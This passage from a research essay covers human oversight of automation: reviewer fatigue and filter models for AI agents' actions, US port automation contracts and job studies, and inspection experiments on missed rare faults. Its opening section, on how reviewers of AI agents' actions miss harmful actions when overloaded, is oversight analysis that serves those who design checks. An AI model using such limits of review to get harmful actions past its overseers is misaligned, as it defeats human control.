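The formulas so far also assume that a person checks the thousandth item as reliably as the first. In an invented example, an agent proposes 1,000 actions, of which 10 are harmful. A filter sends 50 actions to a reviewer, including 8 of the harmful ones, and the reviewer detects 90% of those 8, stopping 7.2 on average. If the reviewer has to check all 1,000 and detects only 40% of the harmful ones, review stops 4 on average.

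Whether the filter helps depends on how many harmful actions it finds and how much the reviewer's detection rate falls when reviewing everything. Reviewing all 1,000 actions would be better if the reviewer still detected more than 72% of the harmful ones. It would also be better if the filter found only 4 of the 10 harmful actions, since careful review would then stop only 3.6.

Limited time could explain the fall from 90% to 40%. A reviewer with 250 minutes can spend five minutes on each of 50 actions or 15 seconds on each of 1,000. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, assume that each extra minute of review removes fewer errors than the last, until only errors that review can't catch remain. Such a curve fits both invented figures if 10% of harmful actions can't be caught by review and zero review time catches none. On the same curve, one minute per action gives about 81% detection.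 If the 250 most suspicious actions included 9 of the 10 harmful ones, checking each for a minute would stop an average of 7.3, slightly more than checking 50 for five minutes, so the best number to review isn't necessarily small.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulated a reviewer who is reliable up to a certain number of reviews and then gets steadily worse. The test set contained 125 coding-agent actions.

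| Reviews before the reviewer tires | Safest share to send for review | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if all go to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan labelled about two-thirds of the actions as dangerous, so these shares would probably be far too high for an agent whose actions are mostly harmless. Turan also acknowledges that the result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire, and is not a finding about real people. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) likewise simulates a person whose accuracy depends on how many cases the system has sent them.

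Some evidence from real reviewers suggests that they check less carefully when they have less time. Frakes and Wasserman, in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, followed US patent examiners through promotions that gave them less time per application. Afterwards, the examiners scrutinised applications less and granted more of them. For AI agents, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a 2025 result in which targeted review improved detection by about 15% over reviewing everything, at the same false-alarm rate.

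Checking less can be a sensible response to a long queue because, as Bartolucci and Vivo point out, each minute spent on one draft delays all the others. In their model, a busy reviewer does best by letting more drafts through unchecked and spending less time on the rest. But errors that escape can come back as repair work and lengthen the queue. Suppose a task takes an hour by hand, reviewing an AI's version takes 20 minutes, and repairing each missed error takes five hours. If errors escape in 10% of tasks, using the AI takes an average of 50 minutes per task and saves time. If they escape in 15%, it takes an average of 65 minutes, which is longer than doing the task by hand.

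Even a good filter can fill the queue with false alarms. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* calculates that a 1% false-alarm rate produces 10,000 false alarms for every million harmless actions. At one minute each, a reviewer would need about 167 hours to check them.

Naito (2026) writes in *Flow-by-Flow* that the number of items multiplied by the time each needs must not exceed the time reviewers have. When it does, reviewers skip items or check them less thoroughly. If *V* is the number of items, *p* the share with errors and *d* the share of errors that reviewers detect, then reviewers report *Vpd* errors and *Vp*(1 − *d*) get through. An overloaded team may therefore report fewer errors while more get through. In the invented example, the reviewer who checks everything reports 4 harmful actions and the one who checks 50 reports 7.2, so a manager who saw only those reports might think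 the first agent was safer.

Naito calls this limit an uncalibrated hypothesis. If it holds and the work to review grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers delays overload by only 2.6 years. A filter that permanently removes 95% of the work, like the one that sends 50 of every 1,000 actions to a person, delays it by 11.4 years.

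## Evidence from contracts and labour records on whether workers keep their jobs

Semi-automation keeps people employed if employers need them for the remaining steps, or if a contract requires employers to pay them for those steps anyway. US container ports provide evidence on both. Unions and employers there negotiate what "semi-automated" means, because the human involvement a contract requires determines which machines an employer may install and how many people must run them.

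### How a semi-automated crane divides the work

A rail-mounted gantry crane straddles and travels along the dense stacks of containers that a terminal stores between the ship and the truck gate. *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump*, an article in the labour publication Labor Notes, describes the semi-automated version at Bayonne, New Jersey. The crane covers part of its path without human input, then a worker watching a video feed lifts or places the container. The employer can assign one worker to several of these cranes, whereas each older crane has at least one operator of its own.

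The saving comes from the time the crane spends travelling, when it needs no operator. Suppose each move takes three minutes and requires the operator for 45 seconds. One operator could then serve up to four cranes, although a crane would have to wait whenever two needed the operator at the same time.

People in the industry disagree about where semi-automation ends and full automation begins. *Port Infrastructure* (2024), a report by the US Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), calls equipment semi-automated if a person guides the container for the final inches, and fully automated if nobody intervenes. Some writers describe a terminal in Long Beach, California, as fully automated, but the International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body linked to the OECD, concluded in 2021 that no terminal in the world was. Without a definition, it is therefore unclear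 what a ban on full automation prohibits.

### What the East and Gulf Coast contract requires

The United States Maritime Alliance's *Master Contract* with the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA) runs from October 2024 to September 2030 and covers container ports from Maine to Texas. The Alliance represents shipping lines and terminal operators, and the ILA represents dockworkers. Article XI bans fully automated terminals and container-handling equipment, which it defines as "devoid of human interaction".

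That is a low bar. One person supervising 20 cranes would arguably be enough interaction to satisfy it, so the ban alone would save few jobs. Other clauses do more:

- **Control of the load.** Employers may run newly deployed stacking cranes remotely, but the operator must control the vertical and horizontal movement of cargo when the crane serves a ship or a truck.
- **Staffing.** Each new stacking crane needs at least one operator while the terminal is serving ships and the truck gate at the same time. When only ships are being served, local negotiators set the number, subject to approval by the union and the Alliance.
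- **Existing cranes.** Rail-mounted cranes already in use keep their current staffing.
- **Ship-to-shore cranes.** Employers may not operate the large quayside cranes remotely at all.
- **Gate checks.** Under Article VIII, clerks must look at every truck movement through the gate in real time, not on a recording, and confirm that it matches the appointment system.
- **Clerical work.** Employers may not use automation, artificial intelligence or quantum computing to perform clerical functions.

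Before the contract's text was public, Labor Notes reported that employers had agreed to add one job for every semi-automated crane, including those already in place. The contract requires at least one operator per crane only for new cranes, and only while ships and trucks are both being served. It leaves staffing on existing cranes unchanged. If a terminal installed 12 new cranes that three operators could otherwise run, it would need 12 operators at those times but could use fewer at others.

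The contract also slows the introduction of new machines. An employer has to describe a proposed technology and its staffing before buying it, then negotiate locally for up to 120 days. Disputes go to a joint committee and then to arbitration. If an audit finds that a terminal operator has broken the technology rules, the operator pays $10,000 a day, and the union can withhold labour if the operator refuses to acknowledge the violation.

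### Which of these steps could catch an error

The contract reserves all these steps for union members, and some of them could also make the terminal more reliable.

| Step | Error it could catch | Weakness as a check |
|---|---|---|
| Operator lifts and places each container | A badly aligned load, or a person in the way | A remote operator depends on cameras |
| Each new crane has its own operator at busy times | A hazard missed while attending to another crane | The benefit depends on how overloaded a shared operator would be |
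| Clerk watches each gate movement live | The wrong container leaving the port | Mismatches may be rare, and the clerk may already have seen the machine's reading |
| Clerk transfers truck appointments into the terminal's system | An implausible booking | Copying data can introduce new errors |
| Senior clerk reviews the system's records | An improper change to a record | The stated goal is to find work taken from union clerks |
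| Employers may not use AI for clerical work | None | The rule also excludes software that could check the clerks |

The gate check seems the most likely to be a real check, because a clerk who watches live can stop a truck before it leaves. But one terminal operator told GAO that its gate handled nearly 5,000 trucks a day. At that volume, a clerk could easily start confirming whatever the screen shows. The clause requires clerks to look, and a terminal could test whether they notice mismatches by sending through a few trucks with deliberately wrong paperwork.

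The crane operator is less likely to approve the machine's work without checking it, because the operator has to move the container into place and must look at the load to do so. But working remotely removes some of the operator's independent information. A few people in the industry told GAO that rain or fog can obscure the view of cameras and sensors when someone sitting in the crane could still see. Keeping operators in the cabs of ship-to-shore cranes may therefore help in bad weather.

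An appendix to the United States Maritime Alliance contract defends human operation on different grounds. It argues that skilled operators can work with two-inch gaps between containers, with help from cameras, load sensors, obstacle detection and controls that stop the load swaying. These aids are supposed to give people "precision comparable to automation". That supports the view that people can do the job as well as the machine, but it isn't evidence that they would catch the machine's mistakes. Most of the aids instead use machines to prevent human errors.

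### Jobs at two automated terminals in California

The West Coast has a different union, the International Longshore and Warehouse Union (ILWU), which accepted robotic terminals in its 2008 contract in return for better pay and benefits. TraPac in Los Angeles and Long Beach Container Terminal then automated much of their work. Employers and the union each paid for a study that covered the results. Both studies were published in 2022, and they seem to contradict each other.

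The Pacific Maritime Association, which bargains for the employers, commissioned Nacht and Henry's *Terminal Automation in Southern California* (2022), as the association acknowledges in its *Summary* (2022). Between 2015 and 2021, paid hours for ILWU members rose by 31.5% at the two automated terminals and by 13.9% at the other terminals in the two ports. Nacht and Henry conclude that automation raised demand for dockworkers.

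*Someone Else's Ocean* (Flaming and Burns, 2022), a study the union paid for, estimates that automation eliminated the equivalent of 572 full-time jobs a year at the same two terminals in 2020 and 2021. According to the UCLA Labor Center's *Automation and the Future of Dockwork* (2024), Flaming and Burns measured hours of dockwork per container and compared hours worked on ships with hours worked on land. Work aboard ship, such as securing containers with rods, is harder to automate, so it gives some idea of how much work there would have been on land without automation. Their estimates ranged from 572 to 627 jobs, or 4.4% to 4.8% of the ports' roughly 13,000 dockworkers.

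Both results can be right, because they answer different questions. Nacht and Henry also report that the two terminals more than doubled the number of containers they handled. If the number exactly doubled, the change looks like this, with 2015 set to 100:

| | 2015 | 2021 | 2021 at the 2015 rate of work per container |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containers | 100 | 200 | 200 |
| Paid hours | 100 | 131.5 | 200 |

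Hours rose by 31.5 points, but they were 68.5 points lower than the same cargo would have required at the old rate. Work per container fell by about 34%, and by more if the number of containers more than doubled. The employers' study compares the new hours with the earlier hours, while the union's study is closer to comparing them with the hours the cargo would have required at the old rate.

Which comparison is fairer depends on where the extra cargo would have gone. According to the UCLA Labor Center, Flaming and Burns found that most of the terminals' growth came from cargo diverted from conventional terminals in the same ports. Those terminals would have needed more labour to handle it, so moving it to the automated terminals reduced the number of jobs. Nacht and Henry argue that the ports were running out of room and losing cargo to Canada and the US East and Gulf Coasts. Any cargo that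 would otherwise have left California added work at the ports.

The employers' argument is strongest for 2021, when a surge in imports left as many as 100 ships waiting offshore and conventional terminals could not easily have handled more cargo. It is weaker for a normal year, when terminals have spare capacity. Nacht and Henry's count of hours also leaves out mechanics, so it may miss some of the work that automation created, since automated equipment needs maintenance and may break down more often.

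The UCLA study had a more neutral sponsor. A California law required the state's workforce board to commission it, and employers, the union and the port authorities all had seats on its advisory panel. The study found no settled answer on productivity, but it reported that driverless vehicles displaced many drivers and left each clerk overseeing more vehicles. The 2023 West Coast contract created the job of "automation clerk" to monitor automated equipment and deal with cases it can't handle. Automation therefore created a new human step, but one person can perform it for many machines.

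Losses can be much larger where cargo doesn't grow as fast. The UCLA Labor Center cites a terminal at Port Botany in Sydney that introduced automated vehicles in 2014 and cut its workforce from 436 to 213 within two years. It also describes a simulation by the Los Angeles County Economic Development Corporation in which more automation left the county with 3,480 to 6,450 fewer jobs after ten years than it would otherwise have had. Unlike the Port Botany figures, these are projections, and they assume that employers would automate 50% to 90% of the port jobs at risk.

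GAO had no financial stake in the dispute, but it lacked the evidence to settle it. It found no data on the effects of port automation, and the published research was too limited to support broad conclusions, so it relied mainly on interviews with 34 ports, terminal operators, unions and other organisations. Some described large cuts in gate jobs. Others had kept their clerks, who now verified information that a machine had read. One operator that built an automated terminal on new land said the equipment needed fewer workers but the expansion created hundreds of jobs. Another that rebuilt its existing terminals said automation reduced dockworkers' jobs while creating some skilled ones.

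None of these studies isolates the effect of keeping a person at the crane. That would require comparing semi-automated terminals with fully automated ones that handled similar cargo under similar contracts. The California evidence shows how work per container changes when a terminal automates heavily, but it can't show how many jobs the East Coast rules save.

### Whether the ports became more productive

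Employment at an automated port depends partly on whether automation attracts more cargo, so the parties also argue about productivity. *Container Port Automation* (2021), the International Transport Forum's study of ports around the world, found that automated ports are "generally not more productive than their conventional counterparts", as quoted in a summary in the shipping magazine Hansa, *Case for port automation not entirely convincing* (2021). A port's size, location and organisation had more effect on productivity. The study also found that automation suits terminals with steady cargo, while terminals with peaks and troughs do better with workers they can call in as needed.

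Nacht and Henry report that the two Californian terminals handled an average of 510 container units per acre, against about 350 at conventional terminals, and processed containers up to twice as fast. The claim about speed is based on a chart of containers per hour of union labour. A terminal can do well on that measure by employing fewer people per container, even if its cranes are no faster. The employers' evidence of higher productivity therefore also supports the union's claim that each container now provides less work.

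The union's study has a similar weakness. Flaming and Burns cite the Forum, among others, when they say that automated ports are generally less productive, by 7% to 15%, but the Forum found only that they are not more productive. A 2017 survey by the consulting firm McKinsey did find that people in the industry thought automated ports were generally less productive, but it collected opinions and did not measure productivity. PortEconomics' *Container Terminal Automation* presents a survey of 32 automated terminals and concludes, more favourably, that most of the expected benefits materialised. This survey doesn't settle the matter either, because terminals that have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on automation may be reluctant to admit that it disappointed them.

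If automation saves labour without attracting cargo, dockworkers lose hours and customers gain little. Contracts can still protect the workers' income. The West Coast contract guarantees eligible workers up to 40 hours' pay a week when they can't find full-time work, whatever the reason. On the East and Gulf Coasts, shippers have paid a royalty since 1960 on containers that ILA members did not pack or unpack, and part of the money supplements dockworkers' wages. These arrangements share the gains from automation with workers without adding unnecessary steps for them to perform.

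### Firemen on diesel locomotives

The dispute over railway firemen shows how long a job can outlast its original function. On steam locomotives, firemen fed the fire and tended the boiler. Diesel locomotives have no fire to feed, but in 1937 American railroads agreed with the firemen's union to keep a fireman on most of them. By the late 1950s, diesels had replaced nearly all steam engines, but the railroads still employed tens of thousands of firemen.

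The union defended the fireman's job as a safety measure. The fireman watched the track and signals from the left side of the cab, looked after the engine during the journey, and could stop the train if the engineer collapsed. The railroads replied that a brakeman often rode in the cab of a freight train and could do the same. In 1962 a presidential commission sided with the railroads on freight and yard diesels. In 1963 Congress imposed arbitration to prevent a national strike, and the arbitrators let the railroads eliminate about 90% of firemen's jobs in freight and yard service, mostly as people left. Long-serving firemen could stay. The union kept fighting the cuts until a 1972 agreement phased out most of the remaining positions through attrition.

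The contract protected employment for at least 26 years after the 1937 agreement. It is less clear whether it also protected passengers and crews. In 1968 the US Supreme Court upheld Arkansas laws that required larger train crews, but described the evidence on whether the additional crew were needed as conflicting and largely inconclusive.

A fireman hired to shovel coal could still be useful as a lookout, although critics called the firemen's jobs featherbedding, or paid work the employer doesn't need. A fireman might have added almost nothing when the engineer and the brakeman were watching the same signal in the same fog. But in a yard engine where the engineer would otherwise have been alone in the cab, a fireman could have prevented a collision if the engineer fainted. A single rule for all locomotives treated these cases alike.

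Automated gates can now collect the information that gate clerks used to write down, and the contract keeps the clerks on as checkers. Their jobs may last until 2030 whether or not they catch any errors.

### Bank tellers after cash machines

Bank tellers had no comparable contract, and for decades they kept their jobs because demand grew. Cash machines took over much of the routine work of paying out and accepting money. The economist James Bessen showed in *Toil and Technology* (2015) that the average bank branch in an American city needed 20 tellers in 1988 and 13 in 2004. Branches became cheaper to run, so banks increased the number of urban branches by 43%.

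If the number of tellers per branch falls from 20 to 13, the number of branches must rise by about 54% to keep the total number of tellers constant. A rise of 43% leaves about 7% fewer tellers in those branches. Nationally, banks employed roughly half a million tellers in 1980 and slightly more in 2010.

Cheaper branches were only part of the explanation. During the same period, American states and then Congress relaxed restrictions on where banks could open branches, so banks would probably have expanded somewhat even without cash machines. Tellers also had less cash to count, so they spent more time selling accounts and loans and dealing with problems.

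The gains did not last. Customers moved to online and mobile banking, which replaced branch visits as well as cash counting, and banks closed branches. By 2023 the US had fewer than 400,000 tellers. Automation looks harmless to tellers if the data stop in 2010, but someone who looks only at later years could wrongly blame cash machines for job losses that came mainly from online and mobile banking.

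Tellers kept their jobs after cash machines arrived because customers still came to branches for things the machines couldn't do. This supports the claim that partial automation can preserve employment, at least for a time. But the tellers' jobs didn't depend on checking the machines, so their history isn't evidence about whether people catch machines' errors.

### Displaced tasks and new tasks

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo offer a general account of these cases in *Automation and New Tasks* (2019). They treat production as a collection of tasks, each of which a firm can give to labour or to capital. Automation affects the demand for labour in three ways:

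1. It moves tasks from people to machines, which reduces the demand for labour. They call this the displacement effect.
2. It lowers costs, so firms may sell more and need more people for the tasks that remain. This is the productivity effect.
3. New technology can create tasks in which people have an advantage over machines, which raises the demand for labour. This is the reinstatement effect.

The first two effects explain the figures for both ports and banks. If automation cuts labour per unit of output by a share *s*, output must grow by a factor of 1/(1 − *s*) to keep total hours constant. At the Californian terminals, where *s* was at least 0.34, the number of containers handled had to grow by at least 52%. It more than doubled, and hours rose. At the urban bank branches, *s* was 0.35, and output, measured in branches, did not grow quite enough to offset the cut.

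Acemoglu and Restrepo warn about "so-so" technologies, which are just good enough to replace workers but bring little gain in productivity, so there is little growth to offset the lost jobs. An automated port that handles cargo no faster or more cheaply than a conventional one would fit this description. So would an AI system that saves a firm a little money on each customer call and sends the difficult calls to a much smaller team.

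Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo estimate that automation of existing tasks reduced demand for labour in the US by about 0.48% a year between 1947 and 1987, while new tasks raised it by about 0.47%. Between 1987 and 2017, the reduction grew to about 0.70% a year and the increase from new tasks fell to about 0.35%. They inferred these figures from changes in labour's share of income within industries rather than counting tasks directly, so other causes of a falling labour share could distort them. The figures are still a reason to doubt that new work will always appear quickly enough to replace the old.

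Checking a machine's output is one kind of new task, done by automation clerks at West Coast ports and by translators who correct machine translations. Whether it replaces the lost work depends on how long the checking takes. If software drafts a document that used to take an hour and a person reviews it in 15 minutes, the firm needs four times as many documents to keep that person equally busy. The firm could also keep the person busy by making the review more thorough, so better checking could also help preserve jobs. But competition pushes firms to shorten the review unless errors are expensive or, as in cases discussed later, a law requires someone to do it.

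### Early evidence on AI

Studies of generative AI have found little effect on workers in general and a larger one on beginners. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations, including software developers, teachers and customer-support workers, to official records of their pay and hours. It found average effects on earnings and hours close to zero. About 8% of the workers reported new tasks because of AI. Some of these tasks involved oversight, such as reviewing AI output or, for teachers, checking whether pupils had used a chatbot to do their homework.

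*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, used American payroll records to study employment since generative AI came into wide use. Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 13% in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to less exposed ones. Employment of older workers in the same occupations did not fall similarly. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people mostly used AI to automate work, and did not appear where they mostly used it to assist. This is consistent with the idea that sharing tasks with a machine protects jobs better than handing them over. But it could also reflect other differences between the occupations, since they were not randomly assigned to automate or assist.

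The two studies are compatible, because an average across all ages can hide a fall among the youngest workers, and a firm that stops recruiting does not change the pay of its existing staff. Other causes, such as higher interest rates and technology firms' earlier over-hiring, may explain part of the American fall, although Brynjolfsson and colleagues still found it after allowing for shocks that affected whole firms. Both studies cover systems that are older and less capable than the agents firms use now, so they are a poor guide to how large the effects will become.

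A fall in hiring is easy to overlook because nobody loses a job. The railroads removed most firemen this way, by keeping the long-serving ones and not replacing them when they left. If firms hire fewer junior programmers or accountants, they could eventually run short of experienced people to check the AI's work, as Bainbridge feared would happen in automated plants.

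## Laboratory experiments on industrial tasks shared with machines

Even experienced inspectors working without a machine miss many faults and reject many good items. In *Visual Inspection Reliability for Precision Manufactured Parts* (2015), Judi See tested 82 people who inspect parts for US nuclear weapons. They rejected 85% of the defective parts, but also 35% of the good ones. At those rates, inspectors checking 10,000 parts, 100 of them defective, would reject 85 defective parts and 3,465 good ones.

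In *Visual Inspection Reliability Study* (See, 2014), inspectors checked small foil tabs for creases, tears, fingerprints and misplaced foil. They first trained until they reached 90% accuracy. They then examined 100 tabs, taking about a minute over each, and rated their confidence in each decision. After that, they examined 40 tabs that an earlier inspector had judged with low or medium confidence. Early results suggested that this second inspection might help, but the full results showed that it was neither effective nor efficient. One likely reason is that an inspector who overlooks a tear has no cause to feel unsure about the tab, so the tab never reaches the second inspector.

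These inspectors missed a fairly typical share of faults. *The Role of Visual Inspection in the 21st Century* (2017), by See, Drury and colleagues, puts the usual error rate at 20% to 30%, although people doing the simplest accept-or-reject tasks can reduce it to about one in a thousand. Employers can't easily lower the rate by hiring better inspectors. Ann Speed, one of the paper's contributors, studied more than 1,000 airport security officers and found no test or group of tests that explained more than 4% of the variation in their accuracy.

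### Why people miss rare faults

Inspectors may do worse at work than in a test, because tests usually contain far more faults than a good production line, and people tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare (the low-prevalence effect). *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites an artificial baggage-screening task in which the miss rate was four times as high when 1% of bags contained a target as when 50% did.

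Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a single session, they missed 12%. Rarity may not explain the whole difference, since the radiologists in the later session knew they were taking part in a study.

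When targets are rare, people's willingness to report them seems to change more than their ability to detect them. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared searches in which targets appeared about half the time with searches in which they appeared less often, usually 2% to 5% of the time. People needed much stronger evidence before they reported a rare target, but their ability to tell targets from other items did not consistently change. Professionals showed much the same shift as novices. The average shift may be somewhat exaggerated, because smaller studies reported larger shifts and fewer than half of the eligible comparisons had usable data.

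Telling people after each answer whether they were right made the shift larger. Caruso and colleagues suggest that when targets are rare, this feedback mostly confirms that people were right to report nothing, which strengthens the habit of reporting nothing. Someone who approves 200 harmless actions by an AI agent in a row may develop a similar habit of approving.

Several obvious remedies for the low-prevalence effect have failed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists experiments that made people wait before answering, or showed them which parts of an image they had not yet looked at. Neither method eliminated the effect. Asking people to pick the item that most resembled the target did eliminate it, but they then had to pick something in every image, including the many with no target. When researchers then asked whether the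 chosen item really was a target, the effect returned.

### Planting fake threats

Airports try to counter the effect by making threats seem more common. In threat image projection, an X-ray machine adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. If the screener flags the bag, the machine reveals that the threat was fake. It also records the share of fakes each screener catches. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that at many European airports, screeners whose share falls below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

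Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes a study in which security agents examined five sets of X-rayed bags. Banned objects were rare in every set except the fourth. The agents detected a larger share of the banned objects in that set, and the improvement carried over to the fifth, where the objects were rare again.

Becker and colleagues tested whether fakes also work when they are scattered through the job. Students looked for a letter T among L shapes in 250 images, 10% of which contained a T. In one condition, the researchers mixed in 50 extra images that all contained a T and showed the students where it was after they answered. This raised the share to 25%, and students found more of the original Ts.

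The gain did not extend to other targets. When students had to look for both Ts and Os but all the extra images contained Ts, they got better at finding Ts but not Os. In a third experiment, where one letter appeared in 80% of the extra images and the other in 20%, overall detection rose from 68% to 76%. Eye tracking showed that students looked first at items that resembled the letter they had seen most often in the extra images, but did not examine more items.

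A firm that plants wrong figures in AI-written reports might therefore make its reviewers better at spotting wrong figures but not invented sources. To improve detection generally, it would have to plant many kinds of error, including those it least expects.

It is less clear whether planted targets also cause more false alarms. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven earlier attempts to reduce the effect. Only one worked, bursts of frequent targets with feedback, and it increased false alarms. Becker and colleagues found no increase, but their students made so few false alarms that a small rise would have been hard to detect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting test cases did not improve sensitivity compared with having two people screen each case.

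The fake threats must also look real, or screeners may learn to spot the fakes rather than real threats. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners at a European airport to rate 600 images containing fakes. The screeners judged 34% of the images unrealistic. In some, the threat seemed to pass through another object or float at an odd angle, and in others it lay where no attacker would hide it. Screeners judged images of loose items in a tray unrealistic more often (65%) than images of bags (8%).

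Screeners at that airport caught 88% of the fakes, a rate that may therefore overstate how many real threats they would catch. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites a miss rate as high as 95% for baggage screeners. That figure comes from undercover tests at American checkpoints, where some testers hid items on their bodies, so the two rates aren't directly comparable. It still suggests that a good score on planted cases needs checking against realistic attacks.

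### Dividing search from decision

An inspector has to find something that might be a fault and then decide whether it is bad enough to reject the item. See and colleagues say that people are less likely to do the search well than the decision. This suggests a simple division of work in which a machine searches and a person decides.

In 1983, Colin Drury and Murray Sinclair compared people with an automated device, using roller bearings for jet engines. In his later paper with See and colleagues, Drury summarised the finding that neither unaided people nor total automation was effective. In 1993, Hou, Lin and Drury found that combinations of people, sensors and computers typically did better than any one of them alone.

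In *Evaluation of Best System Performance*, Jiang, Gramopadhye and colleagues (2003) compared three ways of dividing work between a person and a computer. In the first, the person did everything. In the second, the computer searched and the person decided. In the third, the two shared both the search and the decision, and this arrangement performed best. It probably did better than the second because a person who checks only what the computer flags can't catch a fault the computer missed.

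The finding that full automation performs poorly is out of date, because machine vision has improved enormously since 1983. But it still matters whether the person or the machine does the searching. Sandia National Laboratories, in *AI's eyes to help with component inspections*, describes its move from manual inspection of ceramic weapon parts to an AI system that flags anomalies in ultrasound scans, after which technicians review the results. According to Research & Development World, the software shows the most suspicious places first, next to the raw images. Before, an inspector could work on a part for 45 minutes and discover only at the end that it was defective.

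The new order saves the most time on bad parts, because one confirmed defect is enough to reject a part. To pass a part, the technician must decide how far down the list to look, and a defect that the AI scored too low will be near the bottom. See and colleagues warned in 2017 that when a machine takes over the search, the inspector may become a passive supervisor who makes only occasional spot checks.

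In another experiment, people and a robot shared physical work rather than inspection. Mol, Prendergast and colleagues (2025), in *Fitts' List Revisited*, gave 26 people a simulated blending task, in which a tool smooths a surface and too much pressure in one place removes too much material. Each person tried four ways of sharing control of the tool's position and force with the robot. People overworked the surface less when they controlled position and the robot controlled force than when these roles were reversed. They also found this arrangement less frustrating and less physically demanding. This fits the claim in Fitts's list that machines are better at applying force smoothly.

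People rated supervising the robot while it controlled both position and force as the second most acceptable arrangement. So people may be happy to supervise a machine, but the experiment didn't test whether they would notice its mistakes.

### A robot that missed five defects

Cymek and colleagues recruited 44 students to look for defects in images of circuit boards and excluded two. Of the rest, 22 worked alone and 20 checked boards after a robot. Everyone saw the same 320 images in four blocks of 80. Each block contained 24 defects, which were cracked capacitors, scratches or soldering faults.

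The images were blurred except inside a small square that the student moved with a mouse, so the software could record how much of each board students uncovered and how long they spent on it. Students in the robot group also saw red marks around the defects the robot had supposedly found. The researchers told them to look for defects the robot had missed and remove any incorrect marks.

Before the task, students watched the robot's arm move a webcam over a tray of boards, and they could hear it moving while they worked. But the robot did not actually inspect the boards, and the researchers had chosen its marks in advance. It marked every defect in the first three blocks. In the fourth, it marked 19 defects and missed five.

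Students working alone found 4.23 of those five defects on average, and students checking after the robot found 3.30. Both groups uncovered roughly 90% of each image. Their search times did not differ significantly, falling from about 19 seconds per image to about 11 in both groups. They also gave similar ratings of how hard they had tried and how responsible they felt.

Cymek and colleagues suggest that students in the robot group looked at the boards without paying full attention. Similarly, other researchers found that most pilots looked at a display showing the autopilot's mode but didn't notice that the mode was wrong. If the students did look without paying full attention, a company couldn't detect the same problem in its reviewers by recording how long they spend on a file or whether they scroll to the end.

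The rarity of unmarked defects is another possible explanation. Students working alone had to find a defect in about a quarter of the images. Students in the robot group saw no unmarked defects in the first 240 images and five in the next 80. They may have searched just as hard but become less willing to mark something the robot had not. This would be the low-prevalence effect, which could occur without social loafing. Researchers could separate the two by telling one group that the marks came from a reliable robot and another that they came from a poor one, while keeping the number of unmarked defects the same.

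The result is also statistically fragile. It rests on five defects per person, and the reported p-value of 0.029 appears to come from a one-sided test. A two-sided test would probably give a p-value slightly above the usual threshold of 0.05. A one-sided test is defensible because the researchers had predicted the direction of the effect, but the study needs repeating with more people and more missed defects. The students had no experience of inspecting electronics and did not have to answer for faulty products. But they all had a background in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, so they may have been more aware of this kind of problem than most workers.

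An earlier experiment found no such loss. People working alone, with another person or with a robot filled gift bags with cotton balls equally fast and accurately, though those with a robot partner tended to report less effort. The two experiments may not conflict, because it is easier to see that someone is filling fewer bags than that they are looking less carefully.

Students who checked boards after the robot still produced a better overall result than students working alone. Assuming they left the robot's correct marks in place, they and the robot together caught about 22.3 of the 24 defects in the last block, or 93%. The robot alone caught 79%, and students working alone caught about 80% over the whole experiment. If the students working with the robot had found as many of the defects it missed as students working alone did, the combined figure would have been 97%. Their checks therefore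 added substantially to the robot's work, though less than they could have. Adding the robot saved no labour, since students spent as long on each board with it as without it.

### When one person checks after another

Cymek ran two similar experiments in which some people believed they were working with another person. The task imitated breast screening. People searched noisy images for the letter E and ignored the letter F. Only a tenth of the images contained an E. A coloured frame warned people if they were taking too long. Some people worked alone, and others were told they were the first or second inspector in a team.

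The first experiment used blinded checks. People working alone found 40% of the targets. Pairs found 71%, counting any target that either person found. If each member of a pair had performed like someone working alone, and their misses had been independent, pairs would have found about 64%. Neither position showed any sign of social loafing. Pairs made more false alarms, but only 3 in 320 images, compared with 1.6 for people working alone.

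In the second experiment, second inspectors saw scripted marks that they believed came from their partner. The marks correctly showed every target in the first three blocks and none of the nine in the last. In that last block, pairs found 67% of the targets and people working alone found 36%. Second inspectors found slightly fewer than people working alone, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

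Second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for first inspectors, who knew that someone would see their marks. Second inspectors also averaged 0.4 false alarms over the whole experiment, compared with 3.8 for first inspectors and 1.6 for people working alone. People may put in more effort when they know their work will be checked, and they seem reluctant to add marks of their own when they check someone reliable.

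Cymek concludes that blinding made little difference to how well pairs performed. The second experiment is weak evidence for this, because second inspectors saw no marks in the block used to measure detection and so were in effect searching fresh images, as in a blinded check. The experiment doesn't show how well a second inspector finds an isolated miss among many correct marks, which is the usual situation when someone reviews an AI's output.

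### Why the results differ

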